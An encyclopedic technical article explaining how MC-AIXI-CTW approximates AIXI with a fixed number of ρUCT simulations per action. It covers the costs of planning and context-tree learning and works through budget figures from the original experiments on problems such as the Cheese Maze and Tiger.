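# Fixed simulation budgets in practical AIXI approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW

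## AIXI, its planning step and the need for simulations

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, one that learns from experience how to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The definition assumes unlimited computation, and no computer can carry it out. Since 2009 researchers have written programs that approximate it. The best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, picks each action by sampling hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and comparing their rewards. The programmer fixes the number of samples beforehand. The agent cannot change that number, and its model of the world does not represent it. The program relies on a set number of samples because the computation in AIXI's planning step grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks.

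### The interaction cycle

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The record of all actions and percepts is the history, and what either side does may depend on all of it. Hutter models the two as Turing machines (idealised computers) that share a pair of tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads that. Each machine also has a private work tape.

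The environment waits while the agent chooses its next action, and the agent incurs no penalty for the delay. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this standard arrangement a "two-player, turn-based game". Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, explain that each machine stands still while the other computes, so the agent cannot tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce a percept. They think this is a poor fit to a world that does not stop while we think, and propose a framework in which both sides must produce an output at every tick.

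Hutter deliberately separated data efficiency from computation time, and he calls this separation one of the key insights behind the theory's elegance. In his example, AIXI receives a message encrypted with RSA, together with the public key. The rule for recovering the message is short, so AIXI has very little to learn. Running the rule means factoring a huge number, which could take impractically long, but this doesn't affect AIXI's measured performance, because only cycles are counted and all the factoring happens within one cycle.

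### Learning and planning in one equation

In cycle $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{x_{t+m-1}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m-1}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m-1})\,=\,x_1\ldots x_{t+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $x$ and $r$ stand for actions, percepts and rewards, $U$ is a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), $q$ is a program, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The search horizon $m$ is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the paper that presents MC-AIXI-CTW, print the formula with the last index at $t+m$, one cycle further, though their later formulas count exactly $m$. They divide it into learning, which is the innermost sum, and planning, which is everything to the left of that sum.

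The learning half treats every program as a hypothesis about the environment, with the agent's actions as input and percepts as output. The sum includes only programs that reproduce all the percepts received so far, followed by the imagined future ones. Each of these programs $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

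This is an extreme case of a more ordinary device. An environment model is a probability distribution over future percepts, given past percepts and the agent's actions. A mixture is a weighted average of many such models:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal M} w_\rho\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of models and $w_\rho$ the initial weight of model $\rho$. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. For example, if two models start with equal weight and assign a percept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture assigns it 0.5, and the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture is itself an environment model, so a planner can use the whole mixture as a single model and account for the agent's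 uncertainty about its environment without a separate mechanism.

The planning half is a calculation called expectimax. For a history $h$ and an environment model $\rho$, the best achievable expected reward over the next $m$ cycles is

$$V^m(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{x}\rho(x\mid ha)\,\big[r+V^{m-1}(hax)\big],\qquad V^0=0$$

The calculation takes the maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and averages over percepts, which it does not control. The two operations must alternate in chronological order because a later action may depend on an earlier percept.

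The Tiger problem, one of the test problems in Veness and colleagues, shows this alternation on a small scale. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent knows these rules and starts with even odds. With $m=1$, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, and listening has a reward of −1. With $m=3$, expectimax chooses to listen twice, then open the door indicated as safe if the reports agree, or listen again if they conflict. Two correct reports contribute $0.85^2\times 10$ and two false ones $-0.15^2\times 100$, for a total of 4.975. Conflicting reports have probability 0.255 and lead to a third listen, which contributes −0.255. After subtracting 2 for the first two listens,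 the plan's expected total reward is 2.72. Listening is worthwhile only because it improves the last decision, which depends on percepts the agent has not yet received when it plans.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights above, although another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The value of this guarantee depends on the weights, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the choice of universal machine and prior allows bad priors, under which AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

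### What exact planning would cost

The two halves of the equation fail on a real computer for different reasons. The learning half is uncomputable because it sums over all programs, including those that run forever, and no general test can identify those. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no procedure can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. Hutter's 2003 description of AIXI as "only asymptotically computable" was therefore too generous. Leike and Hutter also found a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin ε of the best expected reward. A practical program has to replace the mixture over all programs with a smaller one. MC-AIXI-CTW uses context-tree weighting (CTW), which efficiently computes an exact average over all variable-length Markov models up to a fixed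 depth.

That makes learning practical, but planning remains almost as hopeless as before. Exact expectimax must visit every possible sequence of actions from $\mathcal A$ and percepts from $\mathcal X$ up to the horizon $m$. This takes time of order $|\mathcal A\times\mathcal X|^m$, which Veness and colleagues call unacceptable for all but tiny values of $m$. Hutter arrives at the same count and remarks that a chess program using brute-force search within a reasonable time plays very badly.

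The Cheese Maze, another of the MC-AIXI-CTW test problems, shows how large an exact search would be. A mouse looks for cheese in a small maze. It can move in four directions, which takes 2 bits to encode. It sees only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls, which takes 4 bits. The reward is 10 for the cheese, −10 for hitting a wall and −1 for any other move, and takes 5 bits. Each cycle therefore has 2 action bits and 9 percept bits. Over the search horizon of 8 cycles, this comes to 88 bits, or $2^{88}$ (about $3\times10^{26}$) coded branches. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 500 simulations before each move, which took half a second. If checking one branch took as long as running one simulation, an exact calculation would take around $10^{16}$ years for a single move.

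The count of $2^{88}$ branches includes every percept code, although most of the codes never occur in the actual maze. The reward takes only three values, and the corridors contain only six different wall patterns, so at most $4\times6\times3=72$ combinations of action, wall pattern and reward can occur in a cycle. Over eight cycles that makes about $7\times10^{14}$ branches, which would take some 23,000 years at the same speed. But the agent does not know at the start which codes never occur. Its CTW model gives every string of percept bits a probability above zero, so an exact expectimax under that model would have to include all $2^{88}$ branches.

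Sampling avoids the enumeration. A simulation is one imagined future of $m$ cycles. In each cycle, the program picks an action, samples a percept from the environment model, and adds the reward to a running total. Percepts to which the model assigns very low probability rarely come up, so the program spends little time on them. For a fixed way of choosing actions, the accuracy of the average total depends on the number of samples and how widely the totals vary, but not on the number of branches, just as a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

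Finding the *best* way of acting is harder, because the samples have to cover many different plans. Four moves over eight cycles give 65,536 sequences of actions, so 500 simulations cannot try them all. MC-AIXI-CTW chooses which plans to sample using ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that concentrates on actions that have done well so far. The quality of the resulting decision depends on how many simulations the program runs, and somebody has to decide when it stops.

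### Settings outside the agent's model

A programmer who builds such an agent has to choose three numbers that govern how much it computes:

- the simulation budget κ, the number of simulations before each action (500 in the Cheese Maze);
- the search horizon $m$, the number of cycles that each simulation covers (8);
- the context depth $D$, the number of recent bits of history that the context-tree model may use (96, or a little under nine cycles of 11 bits).

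The computing time for one action grows roughly with the product of the horizon $m$, the simulation budget and the context depth. Only $m$ appears in AIXI's equation. Hutter's theory leaves its value open, and he treats it as the only important choice that AIXI's designer has to make. The approximation adds the other two parameters.

All three settings lie outside the agent's model, meaning that they are neither actions the agent can take nor variables its environment model predicts. In the Cheese Maze, for example, the agent can only move up, down, left or right, so it has no action for searching longer. Its percept bits encode walls and rewards, not the number of simulations the program has run. The program contains the number 500 as a loop limit, but the planner never compares a future in which it ran 500 simulations with one in which it ran 5,000.

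The model cannot learn about the agent's simulation budget from the history, even though an agent with 500 simulations will act differently from one with five and so leave traces of its budget there. Veness and colleagues feed the action bits into the context tree as given conditions, and the tree predicts only percept bits, not the agent's next action. In the exact equation, the agent's later behaviour comes from the repeated maxima, which assume a perfect choice in every future cycle, whereas the real program will face each of those cycles with 500 simulations again.

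A clock in the maze would not help either, at least within the theory. In Hutter's definition, the probability of a percept depends only on the history, so an environment that reported how long the agent had been computing would not fit the definition. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic", meaning that they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through set channels. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presents a framework at the opposite extreme, in which the environment performs all of the agent's computations.

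The practical agents all belong to the dualistic family. Veness, Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver developed MC-AIXI-CTW between 2009 and 2011 and published the full account in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2011. AIXIjs, an open-source collection of AIXI-like agents that move around small grid worlds, followed in 2016 and 2017. Aslanides and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it with 600 simulations per action and a horizon of 6. Also in 2017, Sean Lamont worked with Aslanides and the same two colleagues on a Monte Carlo version of AIμ. AIμ is Hutter's name for an agent that already has the true model of its environment, so it only has to plan.

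## How MC-AIXI-CTW spends a simulation

MC-AIXI-CTW plans with ρUCT, which samples possible futures one at a time and records their rewards in a tree that guides later samples. ρUCT extends UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* for Markov decision problems, where the current state contains everything relevant to the future. An AIXI-like agent never observes such a state, so Veness and colleagues use the whole history instead and sample percepts from an environment model ρ.

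### One pass through the tree

The root of the tree is the agent's real history. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the history ends with a percept and the agent acts next, and chance nodes, where the history ends with an action and the environment responds next. These correspond to the maximising and averaging steps of expectimax, respectively. Every node $h$ stores a visit count $T(h)$ and an estimate $\hat V(h)$, the mean total reward that past simulations collected between that node and the search horizon.

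One simulation goes through four phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks an action by the UCB formula (explained below), samples a percept from the environment model and moves to the node for the resulting history. It repeats this for as long as such nodes exist.
2. Expansion. When it takes an action or samples a percept that is new at that point, it adds a decision node for the new history.
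3. Rollout. From there to the search horizon it picks actions uniformly at random and goes on sampling percepts, but adds no more nodes.
4. Backup. It retraces its path and updates the count and mean of each node on it.

If a simulation collects a total reward $R$ from node $h$ onwards, the backup is

$$\hat V(h)\leftarrow\frac{T(h)\,\hat V(h)+R}{T(h)+1},\qquad T(h)\leftarrow T(h)+1$$

A node with a mean of 2 after four visits moves to 3 if the fifth simulation brings in 7.

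In the Cheese Maze, a search that starts from an empty tree uses its first simulation for a rollout straight from the root. The next four simulations try each of the four moves once, in random order. From the sixth simulation on, the search uses the UCB formula to choose the move at the root.

Each simulation adds at most one decision node, so 500 simulations build a tree with at most 500 of them. If the model were certain which percept follows each move, 341 nodes would cover every sequence of four moves, but five moves would take 1,365 nodes, and the search horizon is eight. An evenly spread search would therefore choose at least the last three moves of every simulation at random. ρUCT searches some branches more deeply by exploring others less.

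### Where the next simulation goes

At a decision node where every action has at least one visit, ρUCT picks the action with the highest score:

$$\arg\max_{a}\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The division scales the mean reward to the range from 0 to 1 if α is 0. Veness and colleagues shift negative rewards upwards before encoding them. The second term is a bonus for actions with few visits.

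The rule comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) describes the gambler's problem as balancing exploration to find profitable actions against taking the action that has looked best so far as often as possible.

For a worked example, take $C=\sqrt2$, the value in Oakland University's *Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS)*, a teaching page. A decision node has 10 visits. Action $a$ has a scaled mean of 0.6 after 7 of them, and action $b$ has 0.5 after the other 3. The scores are

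$$a:\;0.6+\sqrt2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{7}}\approx1.41\qquad\qquad b:\;0.5+\sqrt2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{3}}\approx1.74$$

so the next simulation tries $b$, despite its lower mean. If the mean of $b$ stayed at 0.5, the rule would give $b$ three simulations in a row and then return to $a$. With $C$ below about 0.33 it would have chosen $a$ straight away. Low values of $C$ produce deep, selective trees and high values produce shallow, bushy ones. Veness and colleagues leave $C$ as a free parameter.

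The simulation count alone therefore does not determine the search. *infotheory 1.1.1*, a later library with an MC-AIXI planner, uses a variant of the formula, which a comment in its code attributes to the reference program. The variant multiplies the bonus by the full search horizon, whereas the published formula in effect multiplies it by the number of cycles remaining. With two of eight cycles left, the variant's bonus is four times as large as the published formula's, relative to the rewards still available, so the program spreads its simulations more evenly near the end of the horizon.

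Once the search stops, the program takes the action with the highest mean, ignoring the bonus. In the example it would take $a$, even though its next simulation would have gone to $b$. The formula is an awkward fit here because a planner keeps none of its simulated rewards, so only its final choice matters. The formula better suits a gambler, who keeps the winnings from every pull and so loses something with each pull of a poor machine. Domshlak and Feldman's position paper *To UCT, or not to UCT?* argues that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for an agent that makes its decisions online, one after another.

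### What random rollouts do to the estimates

The Tiger problem shows how much noise the random part of a simulation adds. If an agent that has learnt the rules picks among its three actions at random, its reward averages about −30 per cycle, because it often opens the tiger's door, with a standard deviation of about 50. The search horizon is 5, so a simulation that begins its rollout after the first move has four random cycles. Their total reward averages about −121, with a standard deviation of about 99 if the tiger moves to a random door after each opening.

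Suppose the agent has heard two matching reports. The indicated door is safe with probability 0.97, so opening it is worth 6.7 on average, against −1 for listening again. While later moves are still random, each action needs about 165 simulations just to bring the standard error of its average down to the gap between these two values.

As the tree grows, selection replaces random choice in the early cycles of each simulation, and both problems shrink. A growing share of simulations goes through the better actions, so the mean returns rise towards the return from good play. With unlimited simulations, the tree would become the full expectimax tree and no rollouts would be needed.

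Veness and colleagues measured what the tree contributes by comparing ρUCT with a flat planner given the same horizon and number of simulations. The flat planner chooses a random first action, plays randomly to the horizon and averages the rewards for each first action. The two performed similarly on most test problems, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their modest choice of problems. The exception was Extended Tiger, in which the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. On that problem, ρUCT earned 3.97 per cycle and the flat planner earned −0.97.

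The flat planner scores close to the −1 that an agent gets for sitting and listening forever, because its simulations undervalue standing up. After the agent stands in a simulation, it opens doors at random, for an average reward of −35 each (30 for the gold, −100 for the tiger). The planner therefore gives standing a low value however well the agent knows where the tiger is, and more simulations would only make that estimate more precise. ρUCT can find the plan because its tree holds separate statistics for what the agent does after it stands.

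Better rollouts also improve performance for the same number of simulations. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a predictor on the actions ρUCT had chosen, then used it instead of random choice to select rollout actions. Performance improved significantly in the Cheese Maze, and results were similar on the other problems they tried.

### When the search stops and what it leaves behind

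The published pseudocode initialises the tree, repeats the sampling routine "until out of time", and returns the best action. Veness and colleagues call the algorithm "anytime", meaning that it can return an approximate best action whenever the search stops and that the approximation improves with more time.

The pseudocode does not define "out of time". In the experiments, Veness and colleagues set the number of simulations for each problem and reported how many seconds they took. With a fixed count, a computer twice as fast would make the same decisions sooner, but with a limit in seconds it would run about twice as many simulations and might choose different actions. Later programs also use a count. *infotheory* loops over a given number of samples, and SG Kassel's *pyaixi*, a Python version, takes the number as a command-line option.

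Neither stopping rule depends on the state of the tree, so the search runs to its limit and stops there whether one action is far ahead or two are almost level.

The program can reuse some simulations in the next cycle. Suppose 300 of 500 simulations went through the action that the agent then takes, and the percept that follows came up in 240 of them. The program can make that percept's node the new root, keep everything below it and delete the rest. The next search then starts with 240 simulations already in the tree. These remain valid samples because the model predicts the same probabilities after a real percept as it did after the identical imagined one. However, they end seven cycles after the new root, while new simulations run for eight.

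Reusing part of the search tree makes the amount of search behind each action vary even when the budget is constant. After a predictable percept, the program keeps a large subtree. After a percept that never came up in the search, it starts again from an empty tree with the usual 500 simulations, so the agent's choices rest on the least search just after a surprise.

Running simulations in parallel also changes the search. Veness and colleagues report promising results from a prototype on four to eight processor cores. *infotheory 1.1.1* divides the budget among threads, gives each a copy of the same tree, and merges the results at the end. With 500 simulations on eight threads, each thread can use at most 63 new simulations to guide its search.

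### How the model produces a percept

Both the tree and the rollouts need percepts, and generating them takes most of the computing time. MC-AIXI-CTW generates a percept one bit at a time, and its basic tool is the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is a one is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

This gives 0.5 before any data, and 0.14 after nine zeros and a single one.

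A prediction suffix tree applies the estimator separately to different recent pasts. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the next bit is a one with probability 0.1 if the last bit was a one. If the last bit was a zero, the tree also uses the bit before it, and the probability is 0.3 if that earlier bit was a one and 0.5 if it was a zero. Such a tree is a variable-length Markov model because it uses more of the past in some situations than in others.

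The agent's mixture contains every suffix tree up to the context depth $D$. There are 5 possible tree shapes at depth 2, 26 at depth 3 and 458,330 at depth 5, and the agent uses a depth of 96 in five of its nine test problems. Context-tree weighting obtains the exact average without listing the trees. It stores one large tree of contexts and computes a weighted probability at every node $n$ above the maximum depth:

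$$P_w^n=\tfrac12\,P_{kt}^n+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

$P_{kt}^n$ is the KT probability of all the bits that followed context $n$, without distinguishing them any further. The product is their probability if the model also distinguishes them by one more bit of the past. At the maximum depth, only the KT probability remains. Each further split multiplies a tree's weight by one half, so large suffix trees start with less weight than small ones.

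The sequence 0 1 0 1 0 illustrates the average with $D=1$ and the first bit used only as context. A model that ignores the previous bit gives the other four bits a probability of 0.023, while one that uses it gives them 0.141. The two models start with equal weight, so after these four bits the second has six sevenths of the total weight.

This method takes little computation because each new bit has only one context, so the program updates only the nodes on a single path through the tree, about $D$ of them. The work per bit does not increase over time, so the agent can run for millions of cycles without slowing down.

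The earlier, shorter paper *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) used one context tree for all percept bits. This can mix different types of information, because a bit that encodes a wall and a bit that encodes part of a reward may follow the same recent bits and be added to the same counts. The later version, FAC-CTW (factored action-conditional CTW), has a separate tree for each bit position in the percept, which makes nine trees in the Cheese Maze. The tree for the $i$-th bit has a context of $D+i-1$ bits, so every tree covers the same stretch of history as well as the earlier bits of the current percept. Each percept bit updates only its own tree, so it still requires about $D$ node updates.

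### Learning from imagined percepts and undoing it

During a simulation, the program updates the context trees with every sampled percept, as it would with a real one, because the prediction for the fifth simulated cycle should use what the agent would have learnt in the first four. Without these updates, the planner could not account for the value of what the agent learns from an action.

When the simulation ends, the context trees include $m$ cycles that never happened, and the program has to restore the trees to their earlier state. Rebuilding them from the real history would be far too slow, taking about 2.2 million node updates per simulation after 2,500 cycles in the Cheese Maze. Veness and colleagues instead undo the updates for the imagined bits in reverse order, which takes 8 × 96 × 9 = 6,912 steps. They also mention the alternative of copying only the nodes that a simulation modifies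 and discarding the copies afterwards.

The environment model is therefore the same before and after planning, whether the program runs five simulations or 5,000. The search tree holds everything the simulations produced.

### The cost of one action

The number of node updates follows from these steps. Every one of κ simulations covers $m$ cycles (fewer only if the program cuts it short, which ρUCT never does). Every cycle has one percept of $\ell_{\mathcal X}$ bits, and every bit updates about $D$ nodes:

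$$\text{node updates per action}\;\approx\;\kappa\times m\times D\times \ell_{\mathcal X}$$

Undoing the updates roughly doubles the work without changing the proportions. The formula omits the computation for the search tree, which Veness and colleagues call negligible compared with sampling from FAC-CTW.

Their search times allow a check, on the assumption that the evaluation runs used the same $m$ and $D$ as the training runs.

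| Problem | κ × m × D × percept bits | Node updates | Search time | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | 500 × 8 × 96 × 9 | 3.5 million | 0.5 s | 6.9 million |
| Extended Tiger | 25,000 × 4 × 96 × 11 | 106 million | 12.6 s | 8.4 million |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 5,000 × 4 × 32 × 4 | 2.6 million | 2.5 s | 1.0 million |

The formula predicts the difference between the first two problems fairly well, since Extended Tiger needs 31 times as many updates as the Cheese Maze and took 25 times as long. It is much less accurate for Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, a repeated game against an opponent with a predictable habit, where each update appears to take about seven times as long as in the Cheese Maze. But the time per *simulated cycle* is nearly identical in all three problems, at about 125 microseconds. Every simulated cycle probably requires some work regardless of the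 size of the context trees, and that work would take up the largest share of the time where the contexts are short and the percepts small. The formula is a good guide to how running time changes with κ on a given problem, but a rougher one for comparing problems.

By the same formula, the agent does far more work planning than learning. In the Cheese Maze, learning from one real percept takes 96 × 9 = 864 node updates. Planning the next move takes 4,000 times as many, because the agent makes 864 updates for each of the 500 × 8 imagined percepts. If computing time is fixed, doubling the horizon or the context depth halves the number of simulations the agent can run.

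### A short horizon and exploration by hand

In principle AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because expectimax chooses an informative action whenever the knowledge gained is expected to increase total reward within the horizon. In cycle $t$, an agent with a lifespan of $b$ cycles can plan over all $b-t+1$ remaining cycles. ρUCT can also explore this way, but it counts only the rewards within its own horizon.

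Suppose trying an unfamiliar route loses the agent 10 points but reveals a routine that earns one extra point in every later cycle. A planner with a horizon of 8 cycles counts at most 7 points of benefit, so it does not choose the route. With 5,000 cycles left, the agent would have gained almost 5,000 points.

With a horizon of 5,000 in the Cheese Maze, 500 simulations would take more than five minutes per move instead of 0.5 seconds. The search would still be almost useless, because the tree would have at most 500 decision nodes and nearly all of each simulation would consist of random moves, which give little information about how the agent would use what it had learnt. A useful search would also need vastly more simulations. Veness and colleagues call the full Bayesian solution computationally intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small.

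The experiments in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* used the longest fixed horizon that was computationally practical, between 2 and 12 cycles in the test problems, with exploration added by hand. While the agent is learning, it takes a random action in cycle $t$ with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$. In the Cheese Maze, ε is 0.999 and γ is 0.9999, so the probability falls from almost 100 per cent to 61 per cent after 5,000 cycles and 37 per cent after 10,000. The evaluation switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. Hutter and Visentin's *MC-AIXI-CTW*, a simple implementation of the agent, includes logs of similar runs, with 5,000 cycles of exploration and 5,000 of evaluation.

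Veness and colleagues justify this by arguing that in many domains a little planning is enough for good behaviour once the agent knows how the environment works. The random actions are meant to supply that knowledge. They were enough for near-optimal play on the smaller test problems, though Veness and colleagues accept that harder problems may need a better method. Random actions gather information without regard to its value, and they rarely produce a long, specific sequence like the one Extended Tiger requires.

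Random exploration also takes far less computation than planning, because a random action needs no simulations. According to the instructions for *pyaixi*, the exploring half of a run is usually quick, and the half in which the agent uses its knowledge is much slower. The agent's model doesn't include the exploration rate, just as it doesn't include the simulation budget. Even when the Cheese Maze agent has a 61 per cent chance of making its next move at random, ρUCT evaluates the current move as if the search would choose all the later ones.

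## Simulation counts in the original MC-AIXI-CTW experiments

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine small problems, including the Cheese Maze, Tiger and Extended Tiger. The agent starts without the rules of any of them. The other six are:

- 1d-maze: the agent starts at a random place in a row of four cells, moves left or right, and earns 1 for reaching the third cell. Every observation is the same, so it has to work out its position from its own moves and rewards.
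- 4×4 Grid: a larger version of the same task. The bottom right corner gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent to a random other cell.
- TicTacToe: repeated games against an opponent who moves at random. A win gives 2, a draw 1, a loss −2 and an illegal move −3.
- Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors: the opponent always plays rock after winning with rock, and otherwise chooses at random.
- Kuhn Poker: a game with three cards in which each player can only bet or pass. The opponent plays a Nash strategy, one that no other player can exploit, so the agent can win at most 1/18 per round on average.
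- Partially Observable Pacman: the arcade game in a 17×17 maze with four ghosts. The agent sees the walls around it and any food or ghosts in a straight line, and it can smell food up to four cells away. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states, and nobody knows the best possible score.

In every problem the agent first learned while taking some random actions, then played 5,000 scored cycles without them. This keeps rewards lost to earlier random moves out of the score. It also allows a different simulation budget in each phase, and in several problems the two budgets differed greatly.

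### Five hundred simulations while learning

During learning, the agent ran 500 simulations per planned action in all nine problems. Veness and colleagues give no reason for this number, but computing time is a likely one. In Tiger, their exploration formula makes about 36 per cent of the first 25,000 actions random. The search chose the other 16,000, which took about an hour at the speed they report. With the 25,000 simulations per action they used for evaluation, it would have taken about two days.

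Veness and colleagues chose the search horizon $m$ (2 to 12 cycles) and the context depth $D$ (32 to 96 bits) by hand for each problem, as a compromise between the agent's capabilities and computing time. In a first draft from September 2009, they warn that the agent cannot be expected to play optimally if the best plan needs more than $m$ steps or if the next percept depends on more than $D$ bits of history.

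Someone who knows the rules can avoid both mistakes. In Extended Tiger, for example, the horizon of 4 is exactly long enough to listen twice, stand up and open a door. The agent cannot work this out before it has learnt the game, so the settings contain some human knowledge of each problem. The reported experiments vary the number of simulations but not $m$ or $D$, so each budget below applies to one hand-picked horizon.

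### Budgets for near-optimal play

For eight of the problems, Veness and colleagues list the experience and search that gave near-optimal play in the evaluation phase:

| Problem | m | D | Cycles of learning | Simulations per action | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 10 | 32 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese Maze | 8 | 96 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 5 | 96 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
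| Extended Tiger | 4 | 96 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4×4 Grid | 12 | 96 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| TicTacToe | 9 | 64 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 4 | 32 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn Poker | 2 | 42 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The simulation budgets differ by up to a factor of 100 and don't increase consistently with the horizon. The 4×4 Grid has the longest horizon but needs only 500 simulations, while Extended Tiger needs 25,000 with a horizon one third as long.

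In a separate experiment, Veness and colleagues varied the budget from 25 to 25,000 simulations. For each problem, they used a model learnt from 50,000 cycles (500,000 for TicTacToe) and rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1. The two Tiger problems required the most search, but 1,000 simulations were enough for good performance on most problems. "Good" must mean something looser than "near-optimal" here, because only four of the eight problems in the table had budgets of 1,000 simulations or fewer.

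A sweep of this kind holds experience constant, so if the score rises with the budget, the reason is better planning, not a better model. Because every budget starts from the same model, the sweep cannot show how a small budget affects learning. An agent that plans badly while it learns will visit different situations and build a different model. The fixed amount of experience is also a problem in Kuhn Poker, where the sweep used a hundredth of the five million cycles that the table lists for near-optimal play. If the score stayed below the optimum there, more simulations might not have helped.

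### The same problems a year earlier

Six of the problems also appear in the 2010 conference paper, with the same horizons and context depths. Veness and colleagues used the older model with one context tree for all percept bits, and scored the agent over 2,000 cycles instead of 5,000. Their budgets for optimal play were often quite different:

| Problem | Simulations, 2010 | Simulations, 2011 | Time per simulation, 2010 | Time per simulation, 2011 |
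|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | 500 | 500 | 1.8 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Tiger | 10,000 | 25,000 | 1.1 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 4×4 Grid | 1,000 | 500 | 0.7 ms | 0.6 ms |
| TicTacToe | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.7 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Kuhn Poker | 3,000 | 250 | 0.5 ms | 0.4 ms |

The simulation budget for Kuhn Poker fell to a twelfth of its earlier value, although the agent had five million cycles of experience in both papers. The budget for Tiger rose by a factor of 2.5, but the time per simulation fell by about the same factor, so the search took 10.8 seconds in 2010 and 10.6 in 2011. Perhaps the 2011 budget was the number of simulations the faster program could run in the same time.

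The new model may account for some of these changes. In the Cheese Maze, the experience needed fell from 50,000 cycles to 2,500, and in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors from a million to 10,000. But neither paper defines how close to the optimum a score must be to count, or reports that the next smaller budget failed, so the figures are best read as sufficient budgets rather than minimum ones.

The 2009 draft gives a minimum for one problem, Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues found that the agent needed at least about 10,000 simulations per decision to play optimally. With fewer, it avoided the doors altogether. The draft's learning experiments allowed two seconds per decision, which was too short for this problem. At the 2011 speed, two seconds would allow about 4,000 simulations.

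### What the tree contributed

A large budget doesn't prove that a problem needs a deep search. The comparison with the flat planner, which builds no tree, is more informative on this point. With equal experience and equal budgets, Veness and colleagues measured these average rewards per cycle, listed here from the largest gap to the smallest:

| Problem | Flat planner | ρUCT | Gain from the tree |
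|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | −0.97 | 3.97 | 4.94 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cheese Maze | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| Tiger | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| TicTacToe | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Kuhn Poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1d-maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The flat planner does well in the mazes because random moves reach the goal more often when they start near it, so a step towards the goal gets a higher average. The gap in the Cheese Maze is tiny. If the mouse never hits a wall, an average of 1.28 means it finds the cheese every 4.8 moves, and 1.25 means every 4.9.

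The flat planner also matches ρUCT on Tiger, which is more surprising because Veness and colleagues describe Tiger as having a significant planning component. The flat planner's later moves are random and ignore what the agent has heard, so their average reward is the same whatever the first move was, and only the immediate rewards differ. Listening always gives −1, while opening the door that looks safer gives an expected −45 with no reports, −6.5 after one report and 6.7 after two matching ones. A planner that picks the larger immediate reward will listen until one side is two reports ahead and then open the safer-looking door, which earns an average of 1.08 per cycle. Waiting for a lead of three reports would average 0.98, and opening after a single report would average less than zero, so the best policy of this type needs no look-ahead.

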